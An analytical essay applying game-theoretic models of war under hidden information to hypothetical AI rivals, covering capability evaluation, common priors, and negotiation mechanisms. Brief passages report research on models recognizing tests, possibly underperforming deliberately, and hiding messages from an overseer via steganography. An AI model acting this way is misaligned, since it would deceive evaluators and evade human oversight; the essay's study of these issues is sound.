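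An AI system could test itself more easily than an army could, for instance by having some of its copies attack a replica of the rival's network. If such a test correctly identifies B's type only 70 per cent of the time, B would put its chance of winning at 0.48 after a result of "strong" and 0.32 after a result of "weak". These estimates are close enough that A does best by demanding 0.62, which B accepts after either result, so there is no war. If the test is right 90 per cent of the time, the estimates are 0.56 and 0.24. A then does better by demanding 0.86, and B fights whenever its result is "strong". A switches to the higher demand when the test's accuracy passes 75 per cent. In this example, an AI system that gets better at judging its own strength makes war more likely, unless its rival also gets better at judging that strength.

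Real developers do not fully understand their own systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the developer Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Anthropic therefore has private information that those developers lack. But METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together.

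An AI system could find it harder to know its own strength as it grows. Goldstein cites Wei and colleagues (2022), who found that models trained with more computing power could suddenly do tasks that smaller models could not do at all. A system that had just made such a jump could not infer its new abilities from its old ones. Both the system and outside observers would have to test it again.

### How well outsiders can judge AI systems today

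METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the best measured model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. A METR researcher forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecast already looked much too low and that the new guess was over 100 hours. If a forecast by a specialist with good access to the data can look this wrong within weeks, a rival's estimate could be worse.

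The tests were also becoming less informative. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

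Changing the test tasks can change the estimate of a model's ability even when the model stays the same. When METR enlarged its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its time horizon estimate fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not focused on such conditions. A rival with only one of these measures could be wrong about whether it was falling behind.

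Test scores can also make a model look better than it is. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automated tests.

A model may behave differently under test than it does elsewhere. In November 2026 three researchers writing for METR compared 19 tests of whether models behave as intended with 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This result bears more on resolve than on strength because it concerns what a system would do. But models may also deliberately underperform in tests. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises this possibility for safety tests in particular.

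Some of the most useful facts about a model never appear in its behaviour. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its progress by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Labs rarely publish these figures, and outsiders had argued for some time about whether pretraining had stopped improving.

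On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures across the industry outweighed it. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used the data to calculate that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. The change began around February, so OpenAI could have known about it for months before anyone outside could measure it.

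It is less clear how much outsiders had missed. In an online forum thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a new model in about March 2026 as two years of research coming together, and the company was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining before then. The objection is reasonable, but gw made it after seeing the data, when it is much easier to pick out the clues that mattered.

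Even the published figures do not translate easily into strength, so a rival that knew B's pretraining loss exactly would still have to guess what B could do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general measure of ability as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage at all. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

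### Whether AI systems are easier to inspect than armies

There is a good case that AI rivals would have fewer secrets than states do. States can hide military strength, as China did when it hid some 300,000 soldiers from the Americans in Korea, and they don't let enemies test their armies in trial battles. But anyone with access to an AI model can run a thousand tests on it in a day without harming it, and a rival can pay to test any model on sale to the public.

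The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, including their abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that AI systems consist of machine-readable code. Together with tools for examining a model's inner workings, this might let them reveal private facts in a form that others could check, which people cannot do with their own intentions. A later section covers how such disclosure could work and when a rival would agree to it.

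However, testing a model reveals only part of its owner's strength. A tester could learn how well one copy of B finds software flaws without learning how many copies B runs, which flaws they have already found or whose systems they have entered. Performance also depends on how much money is spent running the model, and a METR note from July 2026 surveys ways to compare AI agents when this is the case. A rival that tested B's model on a small budget could badly underestimate what B would do with all its chips in a war.

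Monitoring a rival's messages might not reveal its strength. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which Motwani and colleagues asked one language model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-2 could not do it. Without training for the task, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 26 per cent. Success rates rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These are old models, and copies of a single system would share far more than background knowledge.

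## Whether better reasoning ends disagreement about who would win

How far better reasoning would prevent war between AI rivals depends on how much of their disagreement about who would win comes from bad reasoning, and on whether other kinds of disagreement matter too. The optimistic view is that wars start because the two sides disagree about who would win, and that perfect reasoners who start from the same beliefs and see the same evidence cannot disagree. On this view, superhuman rivals would calculate the same odds, find the same bargaining range and settle.

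### How much disagreement it takes

The argument starts from Blainey's thesis that a crisis usually ends in war when the two sides disagree about their bargaining power. As the $100 example showed, no split can satisfy two players who are both certain of winning.

Milder optimism can have the same effect. If each player puts its own chance at 0.75, war looks worth 75 − 20 = $55 to each, and together they want $110. If each puts its chance at 0.65, war looks worth only $45, and an even split still beats it. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances sum to more than 1 + cA + cB. With the running example's costs of 0.1 each, that limit is 1.2. If war costs each side only 0.01, the limit is 1.02, so the two sides need to agree almost exactly on their chances.

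The thesis is hard to test against history. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* notes that researchers often judge each side's prewar optimism only after the war, and can get it wrong.

Blainey blamed disagreement about who would win on "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon separated this cause from two others. Military analysts may disagree because war is complicated and some of them handle the complexity better than others, or each side may know something the other does not. Fearon counted only the last as a disagreement between fully rational sides. Emotion and complexity lead to failures of reasoning, and a better reasoner should make fewer of them.

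*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes another such failure. Suppose two sides each hold resources worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and each knows only its own. Equal sides have an even chance of winning a war, and a rich side beats a poor one with probability 0.9. The winner takes both sides' resources, minus 5 for the cost of the war. A careful rich side notices that the bigger prize comes with worse odds. It has an even chance of winning 195 against a rich opponent and a 0.9 chance of winning 95 against a poor one, so war is worth 91.5 on average and it prefers to keep its 100. A careless rich side multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.7, by the average prize, 145. It gets 101.5 and prefers war.

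### Why perfect reasoners with the same evidence agree

The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information have no reason to assign different probabilities to anything. Under this assumption, called a common prior, any difference between two reasoners' beliefs comes from what each has seen.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have a common prior and their estimates of some probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. This holds even if they have quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

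Aumann's illustration, a coin of unknown bias, adapts to war. Suppose A and B both start out thinking that A's chance of winning is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Each then secretly runs one realistic simulation of the war. A wins in A's simulation, so A puts its own chance at 2/3. B wins in B's simulation, so B also puts its own chance at 2/3. The estimates add up to 4/3, so even with war costs of 0.1 each there is no bargaining range. But if they tell each other their estimates, each can work out how the other's simulation went. Both then know that each side won once, so both put A's chance at 1/2, and any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

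To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's estimate is 0.6. Then A would estimate 0.6 after seeing any private evidence consistent with the common knowledge. The probability given only the common knowledge is an average of those estimates, so it is also 0.6. The same reasoning applies to B's estimate if that is common knowledge too. Since A and B share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so their estimates must match.

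Two sides can know each other's estimates and still disagree about who would win. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and A would win in the first and the fourth. A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. B can tell only whether it is the fourth. If it is the first, A puts its chance of winning at 1/2 and B puts A's chance at 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They reach agreement if they announce their estimates in turn. When B announces 1/3, A learns that the situation is not the fourth. If it were the third, A would now know that it would lose, and would announce 0. When A instead repeats 1/2, B infers that the situation is the first or the second, and moves to 1/2 too.

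AI rivals could exchange estimates many times in an instant, and Aumann's result implies that they would continue until their estimates matched. But the result describes people who trust each other. Suppose each side secretly ran one simulation, and A won both. If B admits that it lost its own simulation, both put A's chance of winning at 3/4, A demands 0.85, and B keeps 0.15. If B claims that it won, A puts its own chance at 1/2, demands 0.6, and B keeps 0.4. Rivals clever enough to use Aumann's theorem would also see this incentive to lie, so neither would believe the other's announcements.

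Keeping strength secret can also stop rivals from establishing that they agree. *Agreeing to Agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2003) works out when two reasoners can have common knowledge that they give the same odds for an uncertain event. One condition is common knowledge that neither can tell whether the event has happened. The paper mentions the odds that one firm is more profitable than another. If each firm knows its own profits and there is a limited number of possible figures, a firm with the highest one knows that it is ahead (ignoring ties), so the condition fails. The same would be true of a war that the stronger system always won, but not of one that depended partly on luck.

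### What a willingness to fight reveals

If A cannot trust B's words, it might still learn something from B's readiness to fight. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Two players each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide at the same moment whether to bet on who rolled higher. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee.

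A naive player would bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But a player who rolls a 4 should realise that the other will also bet only on a 4 or more, so it can at best tie and should refuse. Once nobody bets on a 4, the same reasoning rules out betting on a 5, and then on a 6, so perfect reasoners never bet.

Fey and Ramsay proved a similar result for war. In their model, war happens only if both sides choose it, and either can choose a settlement instead. If B is willing to fight, A should conclude that it has overrated itself or underrated B. If the two sides share a common prior and both can see the war coming, there is no equilibrium in which they fight. This holds even for some poor reasoners, such as leaders who ignore unpleasant news. Fey and Ramsay concluded that mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to gain from fighting, cannot explain war between rational opponents.

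Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), replied that this peace comes from letting either side impose a settlement on the other. Suppose the odds are even and war would cost each side 1/4, so that war is worth 1/4 to each. If the settlement gives one side 4/5 and the other 1/5, the second side would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model it cannot, because its opponent can choose the settlement for both, so peace holds without either side inferring anything.

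They also thought the dice game was a poor guide to a crisis. A player with a low roll gains nothing by offering to bet, so an offer is good evidence of a high roll. But a weak side in a crisis may gain a lot by bluffing, so a threat of war is much poorer evidence of strength.

Slantchev and Tarar argue that a final demand like the one in the running example shows how mutual optimism causes war. In that example, war happens only when A is confident enough to demand 0.9 and B is in fact strong. Fey and Ramsay had already objected that A stops being optimistic as soon as B refuses, and would make a better offer if it had a "hot line" to B. Slantchev and Tarar answered that if A could always prevent war by calling back, B's refusal would carry no threat of war, so A would never need to concede anything.

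They added that A can still be optimistic after a refusal if B has more than two possible types. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and war would cost each side 0.1. A's best demand is 0.85, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses and A unexpectedly gets to make one more demand, its best demand is 0.6, and the strongest B still fights.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, objected that this uses the word "optimism" in two ways, since B is optimistic about winning a war while A is optimistic that B will accept its demand. They also showed that if A had even a little private information, war would no longer occur in exactly the cases where there is mutual optimism.

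Much of this dispute is about what to call the cause, since both pairs accept that hidden strength can lead to war after a final demand. For AI rivals, it matters more whether one side can start a war without the other's agreement, as with a cyberattack. In some of these cases, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, as the next section explains.

*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) shows that good inference can make war possible even between two sides that each expect war to leave them worse off. In a simplified version of its example, two sides each keep half of a prize worth 1 unless one attacks. Each side has a hidden flaw with probability 1/3 and knows only about its own. A side without the flaw beats a flawed one with probability 0.65, and all other matchups are even. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A side without the flaw wins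 55 per cent of the time on average, so war is worth 0.45 to it, less than the 0.5 it already has. War is worth even less to a flawed side.

But if each side expects any sound rival to attack, its own choice matters only when the rival is flawed and so does not attack. Against a flawed rival, war is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to a sound side, so it attacks. War then happens eight times out of nine, although neither side expected to gain from war based on its own information alone. The same game also has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, and the two sides cannot work out which equilibrium they are in by better reasoning alone.

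A rival's willingness to fight is also harder to judge when the rival hides more than one thing. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) presents a model in which both strength and resolve are hidden. A strong country makes a harsh demand, hoping that the weak one will collapse in the first battle. The weak country refuses, hoping to survive that battle and then find that its enemy has little will to keep fighting. Both can be rational and hopeful because they are hoping for different things. Debs uses the model to explain the Pacific War of 1941–1945.

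### Different training and different starting beliefs

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs may read the same data differently, and two AIs might too if their training gave them different starting beliefs, or priors. Aumann himself noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. He took this as possible but not conclusive evidence against a common prior, because each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias. Fey and Ramsay accept that war becomes possible again in their model without a common prior. They also proved that a game between perfect reasoners with different priors is equivalent to one in which the players share a prior but process information badly.

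On Harsanyi's view, disagreements that come from training data are differences in information. One system may have learned from records of cyberattacks that the other has never seen. In principle, the two could share this evidence and come to agree. But a trained model has no list of what it learned and how much each item affected its judgment, so it may be unable to explain why it expects attackers to beat defenders. It may also have reason to keep its training data secret. And some disagreements don't come from evidence at all, because training starts from random numbers and two models can end up with different habits even when they learn from the same text.

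Shared experience can make up for different priors, but it may take a lot. Suppose A begins as if it had watched four simulations of the war and won three of them, and B begins as if it had watched four others and won three of those. Each puts its own chance of winning at 0.75. They then watch new simulations together, and each side wins half. After six of these, each puts its own chance at 0.6, so the estimates add up to 1.2. If war would cost each side 0.1, the estimates now exceed 1 by exactly the combined cost of war, and a bargaining range appears with any further simulations. If war would cost each side only 0.01, they need to watch more than 96. They must also agree that the simulations are realistic, which is hard when no such war has ever happened.

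Some AI rivals may be closer to sharing a common prior than any two states have been. If two companies build their agents on the same commercial model, the agents share nearly all of their training, so most of their disagreements should come from what each has learned since.

### Predicting an opponent that is predicting you

Fearon's distinction between complexity and hidden facts suggests that a good enough reasoner could work out each side's odds of winning a war from the facts. This is harder when each side's plans depend on predicting the other's. Suppose side A can attack one of two networks and side B can defend only one. If both could predict each other perfectly, A would always attack the undefended network and B would always defend the one that A attacked, which is impossible.

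Limited computing power also makes it hard for the systems to predict each other. System A could try to predict system B by running a complete copy of it, but B may be running a copy of A, which contains a copy of B, and so on. Even without this regress, a system that used all its chips to simulate an equally large rival at full speed would have none left for its own planning.

Rivals can agree on the odds even when neither can predict the outcome. With the two networks, each side does best to choose at random, and both can calculate that A has an even chance of hitting the undefended one.

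Disagreement is more likely when the rivals have to approximate. Two chess players looking at the same board can disagree about who is winning because they have examined different lines of play. Similarly, two AI systems with the same facts could run different simulations and reach different estimates. If one system has calculated a result and the other has not, that result is private information, even though the other had everything it needed to calculate it. More reasoning can therefore create private information as well as correct mistakes.

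A may not want to show B its calculation, for the same reason it would hide a software flaw. It is also unclear whether stronger reasoners would forecast a war with each other more accurately, because their opponents' plans would also become more complicated.

### Finding traces and faking them

A can also look for physical and digital traces of B's strength, such as electricity use, chip purchases and probes of A's own defences. If both are superhuman, A would learn more from these clues than a human intelligence service could, but B would also be better than humans at hiding and faking them.

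In the running example, suppose that A initially thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, that a strong B leaves a trace A notices 90 per cent of the time, and that a weak B never leaves one. A then demands 0.5 if it notices a trace and 0.9 if it does not. War happens only when B is strong and A misses the trace, which happens 5 per cent of the time.

If a weak B can fake the trace 30 per cent of the time, then when A sees a trace, it puts the chance that B is weak at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 1/4. This is below the 1/3 at which A starts to gamble, so A still demands 0.5 and the risk of war stays at 5 per cent. If a weak B can fake the trace 60 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 0.4, and A demands 0.9 whether or not it sees a trace. War then happens half the time, as it would if A had no evidence.

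The trace helps A only if A sees it more than twice as often from a strong B as from a weak one, so if A's detection and B's faking improve together, A may be no better informed than before.

A strong B that relies on surprise will want to hide the trace. If A notices it only 20 per cent of the time, and weak Bs do not fake anything, the risk of war is 40 per cent. B has to suppress every clue, because A can combine many faint ones, but this does not help A much when the secret is as small as an unused software flaw.

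### When the rivals agree on the odds

Even if A and B agreed exactly on who would win, they could still fight if A did not know how much B was willing to lose, as in the earlier example where only B's cost of war was secret. Fearon lists several wars that some writers blame on mistakes about an opponent's willingness to fight. In these accounts, Japan in 1941 misjudged how long the United States would fight in the Pacific, and North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South.

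Calculating the course of a war does not reveal B's resolve, but better inference from other evidence could help a great deal, even if imperfect. In that example, B's cost of fighting could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the risk of war was 37.5 per cent. If A could narrow that cost to between 0.1 and 0.3, its best demand would be 0.6, which B would accept wherever its cost fell in that range, so there would be no war. Reliable evidence would be hard to find, because B gains by looking willing to fight, and a superhuman B could probably guess which evidence A would look for.

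## Why no negotiating procedure guarantees peace when strength is secret

So far in the running example, A has made one final demand, and B has either accepted it or fought. Two superhuman rivals might try other procedures, such as a long exchange of offers or a neutral program that proposes a split. Whether any procedure can always avoid war depends on what the two sides are hiding. Fey and Ramsay showed in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that such a procedure exists when the only secrets are the two sides' costs of war. When strength is secret and war would do little enough damage, every procedure carries some risk of war.

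### Studying every procedure at once

A crisis has no set rules for who makes the first offer, whether a mediator takes part, or whether a side may attack right after refusing an offer. Fey and Ramsay pointed out that theorists had often proved a result under one set of rules, only for it to fail under another.

They solved this problem with the revelation principle, a theorem of the economist Roger Myerson. Suppose two sides have reached an equilibrium in some complicated negotiation, so that each has a plan for what to do if it is weak and what to do if it is strong. Now replace the negotiation with a program that privately asks each side for its type, works out what a side of that type would have done, and carries out the result. Lying to the program has the same effect as following another type's plan in the original negotiation. Neither side could have gained by doing that, because the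 original plans were an equilibrium, so neither gains by lying to the program. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) make this argument in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*.

In the running example, where A demands 0.9, the program gives B 0.1 if B reports that it is weak and starts a war if B reports that it is strong. A weak B gets 0.1 either way, and a strong B gets 0.5 by telling the truth and 0.1 by lying, so neither has a reason to lie.

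Every result that a negotiation can reach is therefore also the result of some program to which both sides tell the truth. Showing that no such program can guarantee peace is enough to show that no negotiation can.

Fey and Ramsay added a condition they called voluntary agreements, under which either side can always reject a settlement and fight. Each side can do this after seeing the terms, which may have taught it something about its rival. Each must therefore expect every settlement to be at least as good for it as war, given what it knows by then. Fey and Ramsay imposed the condition because no higher authority can make states keep their agreements. AI rivals would be in the same position unless something could bind them to their agreements.

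### Why a peaceful procedure treats every type alike

A procedure that never leads to war must give every type of B the same share on average, because otherwise types with a worse deal would copy those with a better one. The same is true of A's types.

So a strong or determined side can do better than a weak one only in negotiations that sometimes end in war. Fey and Ramsay also proved the converse, that if there is any risk of war, some types do better than others.

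### When only the costs of war are secret

Equal treatment is easy to arrange when both sides know the odds of winning and only the costs of war are secret. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Hitler's Germany in the 1930s, when the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German arms but did not know how far Hitler would go.

Suppose a neutral program always proposes to give each side a share equal to its chance of winning. War would give each side the same amount minus the costs of fighting, so both accept, whatever those costs are.

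If each side's costs could be as low as zero, this is the only division that can work on average. A side with no costs needs a share equal to its odds of winning, every other type of that side must get the same share, and the two sides' odds add up to 1. Leventoğlu and Tarar had guessed that a version of their bargaining model would have a peaceful equilibrium on these terms, perhaps after some delay. Fey and Ramsay confirmed the terms without solving the model. They also showed that the equilibrium would involve no delay, because delay wastes part of the prize and would leave too little to satisfy both sides.

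The two sides may not use a peaceful procedure even if one exists. In the earlier example of an even fight in which only B's cost was secret, A's best final demand carried a 37.5 per cent risk of war. An even split would avoid that risk, but it would give A only 0.5, compared with about 0.56 on average from the final demand. Fey and Kenkel found that a country that could choose how to negotiate would choose an ultimatum or something with the same result. B would object, since it gets 0.5 from the even split and about 0.38 on average from A's demand, so the two sides would disagree about the procedure as well as the prize.

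### When strength is secret

Fey and Ramsay's example of secret strength is the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. After the 1967 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Suppose A's strength, t1, and B's strength, t2, are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own. A wins a war with probability p = 1/2 + (t1 − t2)/2, so equal sides have even odds and a side with strength 1 always beats a side with strength 0. The strongest possible A has t1 = 1 and faces a B whose strength averages 1/2, so it expects to win with probability 1/2 + (1 − 1/2)/2 = 3/4. By the same calculation, so does the strongest possible B.

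If war costs each side 0.1, the strongest A will not settle for less than 0.65 on average. Every other type of A must get the same, however weak. Every type of B must also get at least 0.65. These shares total at least 1.3, but the prize is worth only 1, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

With other costs, the two shares must total at least (3/4 − cA) + (3/4 − cB), which is 1 or less only if the combined costs are at least 1/2. In that case, a fixed split is enough to guarantee peace, and neither side needs to say anything about its strength.

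Fey and Ramsay's threshold is the strongest A's average chance of winning minus A's average chance of winning against the strongest B. In this example it is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. If the combined costs of war are below the threshold, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war.

The two strongest types cannot both be right to expect 3/4. If they fought each other, they would have even odds and each would get 0.4, so both would prefer half the prize. But any procedure that gave the strongest types enough to keep them from fighting would also have to reward weaker types that claimed to be strong.

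A mediator might try to get the strongest type of A to accept less by telling it whether B is in the stronger or weaker half of its possible types. The strongest A then expects to win with probability 0.625 against the stronger half and 0.875 against the weaker half. These still average 0.75, so any reduction in A's demand when B is in the stronger half is offset by an increase when B is in the weaker half. Fey and Ramsay's proof relies on this averaging, which is why it covers procedures that reveal information in stages.

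In the running example, war costs each side 0.1 and B is weak with probability q. A expects 0.3 + 0.4q from fighting. A strong B needs at least 0.5 to accept peace, and a weak B must get as much because it can pretend to be strong. When q is above 1/2, A's and B's minimum shares add up to more than 1, so no procedure can guarantee peace. When q is below 1/3, A does best by demanding 0.5, which either type of B accepts. When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, an even split would still keep the peace, but A does better by demanding 0.9 and risking war.

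Fey and Ramsay found a similar gap in a model by William Reed, where A makes a final demand and B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything in some range. A fixed split can guarantee peace once the combined costs of war reach half the width of that range, but when A chooses the demand, peace is guaranteed only once those costs reach the full width.

Peace is harder to guarantee when B is probably weak, because a side that thinks its opponent is weak expects to gain more from war. Bester and Wärneryd (2006) proved this in general in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, and connected it to the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that "he who desires peace should prepare for war".

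### What more intelligence could change

Fey and Ramsay already assume that both sides reason perfectly and know how likely each type is. More intelligent AI systems therefore cannot escape the result, because the revelation principle covers every possible strategy and set of rules, including ones no human would think of.

Intelligence could still help by improving each side's inferences about its rival, which would narrow the range of types the rival might be. If each side in the worked example knew that the other's strength lay between 1/4 and 3/4, the strongest types would expect to win with probability 0.625 and the threshold would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) finds a similar pattern in a model of a government facing an opposing group of uncertain military power. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace if the uncertainty is low,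 but one that risks war if it is high. However, a superhuman rival would also be better at hiding its strength, as the previous section explained.

Cleverer rivals could also design a procedure that makes war less likely. Suppose q is 0.6, so that A's final demand of 0.9 leads to war 40 per cent of the time. A mediator could instead ask B in private whether it is weak or strong. If B says "strong", the mediator walks away a quarter of the time and war follows. Otherwise, it proposes an even split. If B says "weak", the mediator proposes an even split half the time and 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B the other half.

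A weak B averages 0.4 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie. When the mediator proposes an even split, A should think B is equally likely to be weak or strong. War is then worth 0.5 to A, so A has no reason to refuse. War happens only when B is strong and the mediator walks away, which is 10 per cent of the time. No other procedure can make war less likely with these numbers.

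*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two sides that could each be secretly weak or strong. It finds that a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents war as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision. Either one must sometimes let the two sides fight when both claim to be strong, because otherwise weak sides would claim to be strong too. In some cases the mediator does better than direct talks, because it can keep a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak.

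The mediator must also be willing to walk away from a peace that it could still arrange. Hörner and colleagues argued that a mediator who cannot commit to this may do no better than direct talks. A fixed program that both rivals could inspect might keep that commitment more reliably than a human diplomat. But A averages only 0.54 from this mediation, the same as from fighting every type of B, compared with 0.66 from making a final demand. A would therefore agree to mediation only if it could not make a demand that B believed was final.

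### The same difficulty in trade

Economists had met a similar problem in trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* considers a seller with one object and a possible buyer, each of whom knows only what the object is worth to them. It proves that if either might value the object more, no procedure can ensure that it changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or a trader takes part despite expecting to lose. This is because each trader must receive something for being honest, and the gains from trade are too small to cover both payments.

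If each trader's value for the object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the subsidy must be at least 1/6, which equals their average combined gain from making every worthwhile trade. Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In one such procedure, each trader names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher.

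A buyer and seller do not know beforehand whether they can both gain from a trade. If they knew they could, the problem could disappear. For example, if everyone knows that the object is worth at most 0.4 to the seller and at least 0.6 to the buyer, both always gain from trading at a fixed price of 0.5. Similarly, when only the costs of war are secret, both sides always gain from dividing the stakes according to the known odds of winning.

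War always does damage, so two rivals, A and B, always know they could gain from a deal, but this does not guarantee peace if their strength is secret. B's secret strength changes what war is worth to A, whereas one trader's private value for an object does not change what it is worth to the other trader. The strongest possible A and the strongest possible B can therefore both expect to win, and no fixed split will satisfy them both unless war is destructive enough.

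### Ways around the result

Making war more destructive can guarantee peace. Bester and Wärneryd assumed that war destroys part of the prize and that the winner takes the rest. If war destroys more than half, an even split always keeps the peace, because even a side certain to win would get less than half by fighting. In the worked example, destroying a third is enough, because the strongest type would expect three-quarters of the remaining two-thirds, which is half the original prize.

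If a strong side can prove its strength with checkable evidence that a weak side cannot copy, the procedure no longer has to give strong and weak sides the same share. The next section covers when a rival could offer such proof and when it would want to.

Binding agreements help only if the rivals make them before they learn their own strength, or if an outsider can punish false claims. Bester and Wärneryd considered a contract that a third party enforces once both sides sign. If each side already knows its own strength, the strongest types will not sign a contract that gives them less than they expect from war, so the contract leaves the threshold unchanged.

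The problem goes away if the rivals can sign a contract before they learn their own strength. In the worked example with costs of 0.1, each would then expect 0.4 from war and would agree to an even split. But if A later found that its strength was above 0.7, it would expect more than half from fighting and would want to back out, so the contract would have to be binding. Two AI developers might be able to make such a deal before either trains its next model.

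Fey and Ramsay (2009), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, found that punishment can be useful when each side's private information is also evidence about the other's. In their model, each side knows only what war is worth to itself, and the two values always add up to less than 1. If A's value is 0.4, for example, B's must be below 0.6, and A thinks any number from 0 to 0.6 is equally likely.

An enforcer asks both sides for their values. If the two claims add up to less than 1, each side gets what it claimed. Otherwise at least one side has lied, and the enforcer gives each side its claim minus 1. Suppose A claims 0.5 instead of 0.4 and B is honest. There is a one in six chance that the claims will add up to 1 or more, leaving A with −0.5. A therefore averages 0.33 by lying, less than the 0.4 it would get by telling the truth. Both sides do better to tell the truth, and there is no war.

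Without the enforcer, either side could fight instead of accepting the punishment, and Fey and Ramsay proved that no procedure can then guarantee peace in this model. They saw this as a link between Fearon's two explanations of war, since the rivals have secrets and also cannot commit to giving up force.

A third party could also pay the rivals to keep the peace. The subsidy must be at least the threshold minus the combined costs of war. In the worked example, where the threshold is 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1, that is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of the prize. War would destroy only 0.2, so the payment makes sense only if the third party has its own reasons to want peace, such as preventing harm to people outside the conflict.

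When war does little damage and the strongest types are almost sure to win, the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize. Fey and Ramsay proved in their 2009 paper that, when the rivals' strengths are independent, threatening instead to confiscate part of the prize does not lower the threshold, because it leaves the rivals even less to divide.

### If war between AIs is cheap, and if it is ruinous

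An AI system that keeps copies of its weights in many places loses little when an attack shuts down some of its running copies, because it can soon start new ones. If its rivals can do the same, and the fighting consists mostly of cyberattacks, each side's losses from war might equal only 1% of the prize's value.

In the worked example, the combined costs would then be 0.02, far below the threshold of 0.5. The threshold would fall to 0.02 only if the rivals knew each other's strength so well that even the strongest type expected to win only 51 per cent of the time.

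Mediation would also achieve much less if war did less damage. In the running example with q at 0.6, the best possible procedure leaves a 10 per cent risk of war when each side loses 0.1 from war. When each side loses 0.01, the lowest possible risk is about 38 per cent, barely below the 40 per cent from a final demand. Bester and Wärneryd likewise found that the risk of war stays above a positive minimum as the damage shrinks towards zero.

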